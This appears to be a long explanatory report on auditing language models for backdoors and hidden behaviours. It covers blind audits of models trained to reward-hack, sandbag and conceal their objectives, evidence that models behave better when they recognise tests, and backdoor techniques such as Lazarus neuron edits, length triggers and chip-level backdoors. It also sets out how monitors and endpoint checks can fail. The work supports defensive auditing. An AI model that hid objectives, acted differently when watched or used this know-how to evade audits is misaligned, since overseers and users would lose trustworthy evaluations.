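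These results are about whole classes of functions, and large neural networks can represent very complicated programs. The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training ever produces anything like an obfuscated program.

Most detection experiments use backdoors planted through poisoned data, which is a much weaker form of attack than the loan company's. The loan company writes the final weights itself, so it can insert an exact signature check. Someone who plants web pages depends on training to turn a few hundred examples into a rule, and the learned rule is often imprecise. The sleeper agents that Microsoft scanned leaked their poisoned examples and reacted to fragments of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods had already exposed poisoned data. Existing scanners do miss such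 backdoors, but there is no proof that better scanners would have to miss them too.

### What an auditor can and can't conclude

If a model's supplier controlled the training and might be malicious, no amount of black-box testing can show that the model has no backdoor. An auditor with only black-box access should say that the tests can't exclude a trigger protected by a key.

The impossibility results don't make it likely that any particular model has such a backdoor. Scans are still useful because they can catch a careless attacker, a poisoned dataset or a natural trojan. The results also make white-box access more valuable, because the signature check that can't be detected from outside may be visible in the weights.

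The bank can also limit the damage without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. If a second, independent system has to confirm each large loan, an approval the company sold is worth much less.

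## What can an audit team find, and how much access does it need?

A scanner applies one fixed method to every model. Human auditors can also talk to the model, notice something odd, guess at an explanation and test it. To learn how well this works, researchers run *blind audits*. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what the behaviour is investigate the model and report what they think they have found. The first team then compares their answers with what it planted. An audit of a commercial model can't be checked this way, so if the auditors find nothing, nobody can tell whether they missed something.

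### People as auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier blind audits by human teams. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways the developers didn't intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

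In the other audit, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), the hidden behaviour was *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model can't solve the problem or is sandbagging.

Human audits are slow to organise, and a team that has learned the answer can't audit the same model again. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can start afresh any number of times, and ran it on the model from the 2025 audit. Results from one model provide little evidence about audits in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of models.

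### Automated auditors

The collection has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another embeds hidden messages about AI welfare, but only when the task looks like producing training data for other models.

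Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had supposedly behaved that way. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. It trained half of them on rewritten answers with the admission removed, and the rest with a method that also penalises the original admissions. Thetendency to reveal the behaviour was lower in the second group.

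The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each audit had three steps:

1. The agent questioned the model and used whatever extra tool it had, until it had written 25,000 tokens.
2. It made ten predictions of what the hidden behaviour was.
3. A second language model checked whether any of the ten was right.

The team repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model and set its general instructions. Three of the extra tools changed how the model received its text. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply, much as in the first step of Microsoft's scanner. With *text completion*, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any chat. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which another language model wrote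 and ran many varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

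The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. For models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Assisted text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits of the document-trained models, partly because a model trained on documents about itself will write more of them. Nobody knows which kind of training is closest to how a real hidden behaviour would arise.

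The results also differed greatly between behaviours:

| Hidden behaviour | Plain chat | With a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that might harm animals | 60 of 64 | Petri: 37 of 64 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | Petri: 41 of 64 |
| Criticises AI regulation when discussing specific laws (one model) | 1 of 16 | Sparse autoencoder: 8 of 16; assisted text completion: 15 of 16 |
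| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise (two models) | Rarely | Assisted user sampling: 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 |

The last behaviour is the closest to a backdoor with a meaning-based trigger. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an employee of different AI companies, asked the same questions each time, and compared the answers.

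### Evidence is not a diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, often because the agent didn't use it. In two thirds of the audits that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and many of its questions were about problems Petri had flagged. Honesty steering made the agent perform worse, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

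The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agent reported flattery instead.

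White-box tools raised the average result on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training. Access to the internals may still be useful. The tools' raw output is long and noisy, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of it.

The success rates may overstate the auditing agent's ability for three reasons. The agent had ten guesses, and someone would still have to find out which one was right. The team also tuned its tools on 12 of the models, including the one that criticises AI regulation. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that had none.

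### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download all the weights, or use an online interface that returned the models' answers and internal activations. They also got a small warm-up model they could run themselves. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by a two-person team, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on the backdoors.

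Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, both by unsuccessful entrants, summarise them:

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 of roughly 100 |
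| Model 1 | A grid of dots and capital Os | Treats it as a board in the Game of Life and works out the next step | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

Two of the three backdoors were never fully identified, even though the entrants knew that every model had one, which a real auditor would not know. But many entrants worked in their spare time and could not afford to run a model of about 600 gigabytes for long. These backdoors were hard to find for amateurs with limited computing power, but a well-funded team might do better.

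What worked was to compare each model's weights with those of the public original. On the warm-up model, several entrants exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_original + α · (W_backdoored − W_original)

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the backdoored one. At around α = 5, the model started reciting the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it mostly produced gibberish. This method reveals the behaviour without auditors having to guess it first. Entrants then looked for the trigger among prompts about mathematics. They found it easily because the backdoor often fired at any mention of pi, which Jane Street had not intended.

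Running an exaggerated copy of the large models was too expensive for most people. One entrant, an astrophysicist, describes a cheaper method in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. He had spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day he downloaded the weights, subtracted those of the original model, extracted the main directions of the change and listed the tokens closest to them. For model 1, many of these tokens contained "O" or ".O". He gave the list to Google's Gemini, which after a few rounds suggested trying a grid. When given one, model 1 simulated the Game of Life, but model 2 did not. Model 1 did not run the simulation when the prompt began with "Solve this:", so a tester who had put the grid inside an ordinary question would have missed the backdoor. The same analysis gave him nothing useful for models 2 and 3.

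### Convincing wrong answers

One failed attempt came in March, when Kruger announced that he had found the triggers of all three large models. His answer for model 1 was "Current date: October 2025". With that text in its instructions, the model complied with a request to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused. Kruger tried other months and years, and none had this effect. Another participant congratulated him on solving the puzzle.

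All three answers were wrong, and Kruger said so publicly when the results came out. He now attributes the "I hate you" replies to the model's general readiness to play along. The dots and Os had also appeared in his own analysis of model 1's weights, but he discarded them as noise because "October" looked more like a trigger. A date fitted what he knew from *Sleeper Agents* better than a board game did.

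The two-person team used even better controls. For each large model, it found a word that the model could be made to repeat endlessly, then searched for prompts that caused the repetition. The search failed when the team tried one model's word on another model, and when it ran the search on the original DeepSeek-V3. Yet the team's answer for model 1 was wrong, and its answers for the other two did not count as solutions. Comparing a model with the original can show that fine-tuning caused a behavior, but that behavior may be one of fine-tuning's many unintended side effects.

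*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes another false lead. When its instructions included "Current year: 2025.", model 1 wrote a login check that compared passwords in plain text. Without that line, it had used a safer method. The change looked just like the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, but the instruction "Hello." had the same effect, and the year 2026 did not. The entrant ruled out many such possible triggers by changing one detail at a time.

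Most entrants expected a backdoor to make the model do something bad. Model 1's backdoor made it work out a step in the Game of Life, which is harmless, so an audit that checks only for harmful outputs would have passed the model even if the trigger had come up by chance. That may be acceptable to a company, but not to an auditor who has to say whether anyone tampered with the model.

### What each kind of access makes possible

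In AuditBench, the best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but in the Jane Street puzzle, the only large backdoor that anyone found was discovered through the weights. These results are consistent. Most AuditBench behaviours show up across many conversations, so an agent that tries enough varied prompts will find them. The Jane Street backdoor is triggered by a bare grid of dots and Os, which hardly anyone would send to a model. Auditors depend more on methods other than prompting when the trigger is rarer.

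Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to prompts | Fixed tests, hand-written attacks, and attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Searches that can tell when they are getting closer |
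| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, study of the internals, and a search for abilities that training has only suppressed |
| "Outside-the-box" | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, and choosing tests the developer left out |

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a finite number of prompts can show that a fault exists but not that it doesn't. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's activations. If they can't, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to them. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for such checks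 are imperfect, and the signature backdoors show that even full access to the weights doesn't guarantee success.

They also point out that a product may combine a model with filters on its inputs and outputs. A black-box auditor can't test them separately, so a model with a serious fault may pass because a filter catches the prompts in the test. Black-box tests also give little guidance for repairs. Often the developer can only train the model on the failed examples, which may leave the underlying fault in place.

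Access to training data would help an auditor check a suspected trigger. In the puzzle, a single search for "October 2025" could have shown Kruger whether anyone had trained model 1 to react to it. Data access is less useful for finding a trigger to check, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for could read for years without noticing them. Data access doesn't help at all if the attacker edited the weights directly.

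*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access, but only as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits work for any type of model, carry less risk of leaks, and examine the behaviour that users will encounter. An auditor looking for a hidden rule with a rare trigger almost always needs more access. The term "black-box" can also cover different levels of access. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion examine only the model's outputs, but they require control over the exact text it receives, which customers of a chat product don't usually have. An audit report should therefore list the auditor's tools and permissions, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

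### Secrecy and security

Developers fear that auditors will leak a model's weights or trade secrets. Leaked weights could also hurt the public, because whoever obtained them could remove the model's safeguards. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that checking inputs and outputs would always be better than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the risk of leaks seriously and propose three kinds of protection.

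The first option, a technical one, is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and have auditors send in programs that run there and return results. In one version, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access. Deciding which results are safe to return is difficult. A small subset of the weights reveals little, but the products of weights and activations can let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over such requests, and say that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, complete and secure at once. Auditors must also be able to trust that the model they are testing is the one customers use.

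Auditors could instead work on the developer's premises, in a secure room with full access. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them, from about 80 countries. Legal safeguards would provide the remaining protection, as they do for financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under non-disclosure agreements, professional standards and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think that such measures could reduce the risk to roughly that posed by the developer's own staff, who know the same secrets and regularly move to competitors.

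These answers seem adequate for most of a backdoor audit's needs. Comparing two sets of weights or searching the training data for a string produces a short list that a developer could inspect before releasing the list. The larger obstacle is probably that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless a law requires them to grant it.

### When the trigger is "this is not a test"

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* credits black-box audits with showing how a system would behave in practice. That holds only if the model behaves the same way during an audit as it does in use. Suppose a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them:

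- f(x) = careful behaviour, if x looks like a test;
- f(x) = g(x), its usual behaviour, otherwise.

A model that misbehaves only outside tests has the same form as one with a backdoor whose trigger is "this is not a test". Nobody has to plant this backdoor, because tests often resemble each other more than they resemble real use, and a model may pick up the difference in training. It is worse in one respect than an ordinary backdoor, which rarely causes harm because its trigger is rare. Here, nearly every real conversation contains the trigger, and the tests don't.

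If a model misbehaves at a rate d when it doesn't recognise a test, and recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tester will measure

measured rate = (1 − r) · d

With d = 5% and r = 80%, the rate measured in the tests is 1%. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero, however many tests of the same kind the team runs.

### How often models recognise tests

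Researchers measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by asking it, by reading what it writes while it works, or by looking for signs in its activations. These methods can give very different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who only read the transcripts would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

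*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. It also cites another report, based on activations, that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and in 16% of a test of destructive actions in coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Part of this gap may reflect the difference between programming problems and ordinary chats, so a comparison with real programming work would be more informative.

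Some tests have this problem less than others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found very few explicit mentions of being tested. The paper treats this count as a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises work in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove the thought that it was being tested. This changed how often the model took covert actions. The same effect makes repairs hard to judge. When OpenAI trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* warns that part of the apparent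 improvement may come from better recognition of tests.

### What auditors do about it

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use, and auditors can now measure whether they have succeeded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mixes transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use and measures how well models tell them apart. It scores each model and each test, so an auditor can drop or rewrite the tests that models recognise most easily. But later models may recognise tests that today's models don't, as the jump between the two versions of Opus suggests.

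With white-box access, auditors can also look for the direction in the activations that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. To check that such methods work, researchers build models with a known reaction to tests. One such model adds type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program expects, when it recognises a test. The hints are harmless, but researchers can use them to tell whether the model has recognised a test, even if it never says so. If a method makes the hints disappear, that is some evidence that it has made the model act as it would in use. It is less certain that the method would work on a model that learned to recognise tests on its own.

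Auditors can also make narrower claims. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure, TRACE, that checks existing test results for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and produces a restricted claim instead of a score. An auditor might report that a model showed such signs in a quarter of all tests, that it refused 98% of harmful requests in the rest, and that nobody examined its activations.

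## What must be checked again after deployment, and when?

Auditors test particular weights, running in particular software, against the attacks they know about. Any of these can change after deployment. The developer may fine-tune the model again, and the company that runs it may give it new instructions, connect it to more tools or move it to different chips. Companies also compress models by *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory.

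Customers who reach a model over the internet may not hear about such changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list several that a provider could make without announcing them, such as serving a quantised version to save money or switching to a smaller model at busy times. They also cite three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. Each time, users of the social network X got a version with an altered *system prompt*, the instructions an operator puts before every conversation. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Comparing weights would not have revealed these changes, because the system prompt is not part of the weights.

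A result can also go out of date while the system stays the same. CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for one model, and the success rate rose from 11% with the old attacks to 81% with the new ones. New kinds of backdoor also appear. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the main idea behind Lazarus in February 2026, but Microsoft didn't publish the technique until November. Most outside auditors who inspected a model in the meantime would not have known to look for it.

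### Checking that the weights are the same

The easiest check is whether the files are still the ones the auditors tested. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The auditors record the hashes of the files they tested, and the operator's software recomputes and compares them each time it loads the model.

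The list has to include everything that affects the model's behaviour. The attacker in the GGUF malware campaign altered the chat template, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched. The recorded hashes should come from a source other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the model there can probably replace the hash too.

A *signed model* addresses that last problem. The developer adds a digital signature to the hash, and an attacker who replaces the file can't forge that signature. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes Lazarus, recommends a signed record of where a model came from, which earlier versions it derives from and how developers fine-tuned it afterwards. It names two existing schemes for such records, AIBOM and C2PA (originally a way to authenticate photographs and other media). It also warns that a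 signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the model is safe. Checking the signature only on arrival isn't enough, because someone could alter the stored copy later.

Hashes and signatures can only verify exact copies. Many people download a quantised, fine-tuned or merged version of a model from a third party. The modified version's hash will differ from the original's even if nobody has tampered with it, so the auditor has to examine how the weights differ.

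### What Lazarus changes, and what auditors can see

Zeng and colleagues showed that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in models meant for use as agents. They edited dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on a model's ordinary predictions, so that the model produced a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared.

An edited agent model with 8 billion parameters predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test contexts that contained the trigger and in none of the others. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the rate with the trigger was 51% when the team fitted the edit to 23 examples and 84% when it used about 2,400. The team checked what each model would write next in recorded tasks, so these figures don't measure how often an agent acting freely would complete an attack.

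The edits only slightly lowered scores on standard evaluations. The larger model originally solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and two edited versions each solved 37. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in one version and 60.4% in the other. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and a buyer who had only the edited model would have nothing to compare its scores with.

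Zeng and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find the edits without having the original weights. They gave 114 edited models and 103 clean ones to two AI systems, which had up to two hours to inspect each:

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

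In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra never declared a model clean, so a company could use it to flag models but not to approve them. Claude Opus 5.5 approved nearly all the clean models, but also 47 that contained a backdoor.

The team then used the AI auditors' clues, and others from its own analysis of the attack, to build an automatic detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

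All the edited models were made from the same three originals with the same technique. Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief, also told ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues likewise call for tests on other kinds of edit. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a later study of such attacks, adds that their success rates can't be compared directly because researchers build and test these backdoors differently.

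### Comparing a model with its original

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind Lazarus, told Pogorelec that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals. If a supplier claims to have delivered an exact copy, any difference is a warning sign. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, such a comparison can reveal even tiny alterations.

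A fine-tuned copy requires more interpretation because almost every weight may have changed. The auditor can measure how much each neuron n changed relative to its original size:

change(n) = ‖w_copy(n) − w_original(n)‖ ÷ ‖w_original(n)‖

Here w(n) is the list of the neuron's weights. Microsoft expects ordinary fine-tuning to make small changes to many neurons, and an implanted backdoor to make large changes to a few. If nearly all of a layer's 12,000 neurons changed by about 1% but seven changed by 200%, the auditor can start by examining those seven.

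The detection rates for Lazarus come from methods that don't use the original weights, so they don't measure how well this comparison works on fine-tuned copies. The comparison should work best against edits like these, which are concentrated in a few neurons. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples to plant a backdoor makes small changes to many neurons, much as honest fine-tuning does. Attackers can also design their changes to evade such comparisons, as Khilar's experiments with a related method showed.

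Comparing a copy's weights with the developer's official release cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the release. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining text, or an insider edited the weights before the developer signed them, the release and every copy contain the same backdoor, and subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels it out. The signature is also valid, because the developer signed the model without knowing about the backdoor. A clean comparison therefore rules out only tampering since the release, and the customer still needs to scan or audit the release itself.

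### Is the provider still serving the audited model?

Customers often can't inspect a model's weights. They send prompts to an *API endpoint*, an internet address where a provider runs the model, and get answers back. But they can test whether the answers probably still come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only black-box access to the service. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model. If there is no trusted copy, answers that the tester saved from the endpoint at an earlier date can take its place. The test then compares answers to the same prompt, counting how many positions in the two texts hold the same token. From these counts it calculates a distance between the two sources:

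distance = A + B − 2C

A is the average match between two answers from the trusted copy, B is the average match between two answers from the endpoint, and C is the average match between one answer from each. Suppose A is 12 matching positions. If the endpoint runs the same model, B and C should also be about 12, and the distance about zero. If the endpoint's answers match each other more often, with B at 20 and C at 13, the distance is 6.

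Even two batches of answers from the same model will differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate the distance for each split. If the real distance is greater than 99% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ, with about a 1% risk of a false alarm.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. The changes included quantisation and *watermarking*, which alters a model's word choices so that its output can be recognised later. The test was much weaker when the only change was a mild reduction in numerical precision. It also detected fine-tuning that had little to do with the prompts. After only 42 training steps on computer code, it detected a change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia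 articles more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At the false alarm rate they chose, they would expect fewer than one such result by chance. The answers from one provider's version of a small Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any changes that would affect the output.

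A difference doesn't necessarily make a service worse or unsafe, and the measured distance was only moderately linked to accuracy on programming problems. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

When a model's weights are public, auditors can also compare the endpoint with a local copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer from the endpoint for each prompt and typically 100 from the local copy, then measures how highly the local model ranks the endpoint's choices. If both run the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly.

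### Cheaper tests, and honest differences

A one-dollar test is affordable once but expensive for a customer to run every hour on many endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost by using *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some providers return these for the most likely tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities.

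The log probabilities vary slightly even if the model is unchanged, because the provider processes requests from different customers together and may send them to different machines. The tester therefore repeats the request ten times at each date, averages the value for each token, and measures how far these averages have moved:

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|

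Random regrouping again shows how large S could be by chance. On a benchmark of 290 altered models, this method had a ROC-AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The benchmark includes much smaller changes than their own simulations, down to a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with the older test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

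Researchers have since reduced the cost for the other endpoints too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability. A tiny change to the model can then alter which token it outputs. The method reads only the output text and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method.

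Resellers are a particular concern because they can profit by sending a customer's requests to a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ most, and compares the answers with those of the genuine model. It detected all 155 test substitutions with no false alarms. Among 28 endpoints from real resellers, 7 were inconsistent with the advertised model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of 17 such services in which 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check, and some sent requests for GPT-5 to a much smaller model. The studies covered different services and used different tests, so their results don't show whether substitution is becoming more common.

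The tests can also wrongly flag honest providers, because there are many legitimate ways to run the same model and a sensitive test may flag them all. AgentProv compares which tools an agent chooses in set situations, rather than its wording. It distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to accept the normal range of honest setups. The test kept false alarms within the intended limit on 26 honest endpoints. With a few hundred requests, it could detect a provider that sent only 10% of requests to another model.

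The test's tolerance should depend on what the customer wants to know. Someone who suspects a reseller of fraud needs a test that ignores harmless differences. An auditor who wants to know whether an old result still applies should prefer a sensitive test and, if it detects a difference, ask the provider what changed.

Neither kind of test can reliably rule out an added backdoor. A Lazarus model answers ordinary prompts very much as the original does, and the edit affects a handful of neurons. Chauvin and colleagues tested changes that affect many weights, such as fine-tuning and random noise, so we can't tell from their results whether log probabilities would reveal such a small edit. A provider that recognises the test prompts could also send those to the genuine model and everything else to another. Mixing test prompts with normal traffic makes this harder.

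### Why the assembled system needs its own tests

Even if every component has passed a test, the finished system may contain a backdoor that none of those tests could activate. An attacker can build one that needs several components, or a later change, before it does anything:

- *BadBone* describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the model as supplied and becomes active only when a customer adapts the model to a task. A scan of the downloaded model comes too early.
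- *MetaBackdoor* uses the length of the input as the trigger. The words can be entirely harmless, so a filter that reads them has nothing to find, and a short test prompt may never reach the required length.
- *HAMLOCK* splits the backdoor between the model and the chip it runs on. Altered neurons signal that the trigger is present, and a hidden circuit in the chip then changes the output. Auditors who run the model on their own hardware see normal behaviour.

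Compression can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* demonstrates one that has no effect in the full-precision model but starts working when a standard tool converts the model for use on small devices. The auditor therefore needs to test the compressed version that customers will run.

The same backdoor can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, because an agent's command does nothing unless it has the format that the surrounding software expects. Zeng and colleagues tested one edited model with three agent programs, and it produced the attacker's command in the correct format in 26%, 75% and 40% of contexts that contained the trigger. The 40% was for a format that the team had left out when fitting the edit. A tester who ran this model in a plain chat window might see some odd text but no harm.

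Tools also give a trigger more ways to reach the model. In some of the Lazarus experiments, the trigger appeared in text that a tool returned partway through a task. So even if a team has tested an agent thoroughly, connecting it to a new database could expose it to text that none of the test tasks contained.

A realistic final test uses the product as it will run, with the same compression, system prompt, agent software, tools and type of chip. It includes inputs as long as those customers will send. If hardware is a concern, the tester can run the same inputs on chips from an independent supplier and investigate any difference that rounding can't explain. But this comparison reveals a HAMLOCK backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger.

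### Monitoring requests in use

After deployment, attackers and customers supply inputs that the testers didn't think of. Operators can watch for signs that one of these inputs has activated a backdoor or that an attack has succeeded.

An *input filter* examines each request before it reaches the model. Some filters compare the text with known attacks, and others look for statistically unusual strings. They are quick and work with any model. But the Lazarus triggers included an ordinary host name of the kind a system administrator's agent reads routinely, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop legitimate work.

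An *activation probe* reads the model's internal state instead. It is a small classifier that takes the activations h(x) for an input x and calculates a score:

score(x) = w · h(x) + b

The numbers w and b come from training on examples of normal and suspicious activity. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds little computation, but the operator needs white-box access. In TrojAI's experiments, the mean best ROC-AUC for probes was 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how the test team had trained the backdoor. A defender can't choose how an attacker trains a backdoor, so the lower figure is as relevant as the higher one.

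*Anomaly detection* requires no examples of attacks. The operator records normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. A 2026 method called functional attribution measures how well a set of trusted examples explains an output, and treats the output as suspicious if they don't explain it. Such methods might detect unfamiliar triggers, but they can also flag innocent changes in customer behavior, such as when a company opens an office abroad and its staff start writing in a new language.

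Operators can also monitor what an agent does. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to log commands, file changes and network connections. These logs can help reveal a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command, even if the trigger looked harmless, because they record the command itself. Operators should store the logs where the agent can't alter them.

### How many alerts people can check

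A large service can produce more alerts than anyone can read. Suppose that it handles 10 million harmless requests a day and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%:

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 false alerts a day

If a person needs three minutes for each alert, checking them all would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. As with scans of large model collections, nearly all the alerts would be false because attacks are rare.

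The operator could raise the threshold, but would then miss more attacks. TrojAI's two probe scores imply very different detection rates at a strict threshold. If the operator allows 0.1% false positives, a probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.998 catches about 84% of triggered inputs, while one with a ROC-AUC of 0.865 catches about 6%. These estimates assume that the scores of harmless and triggered inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Real scores won't fit this assumption exactly, but a probe with a respectable ROC-AUC can still be useless at the false positive rate a busy service needs.

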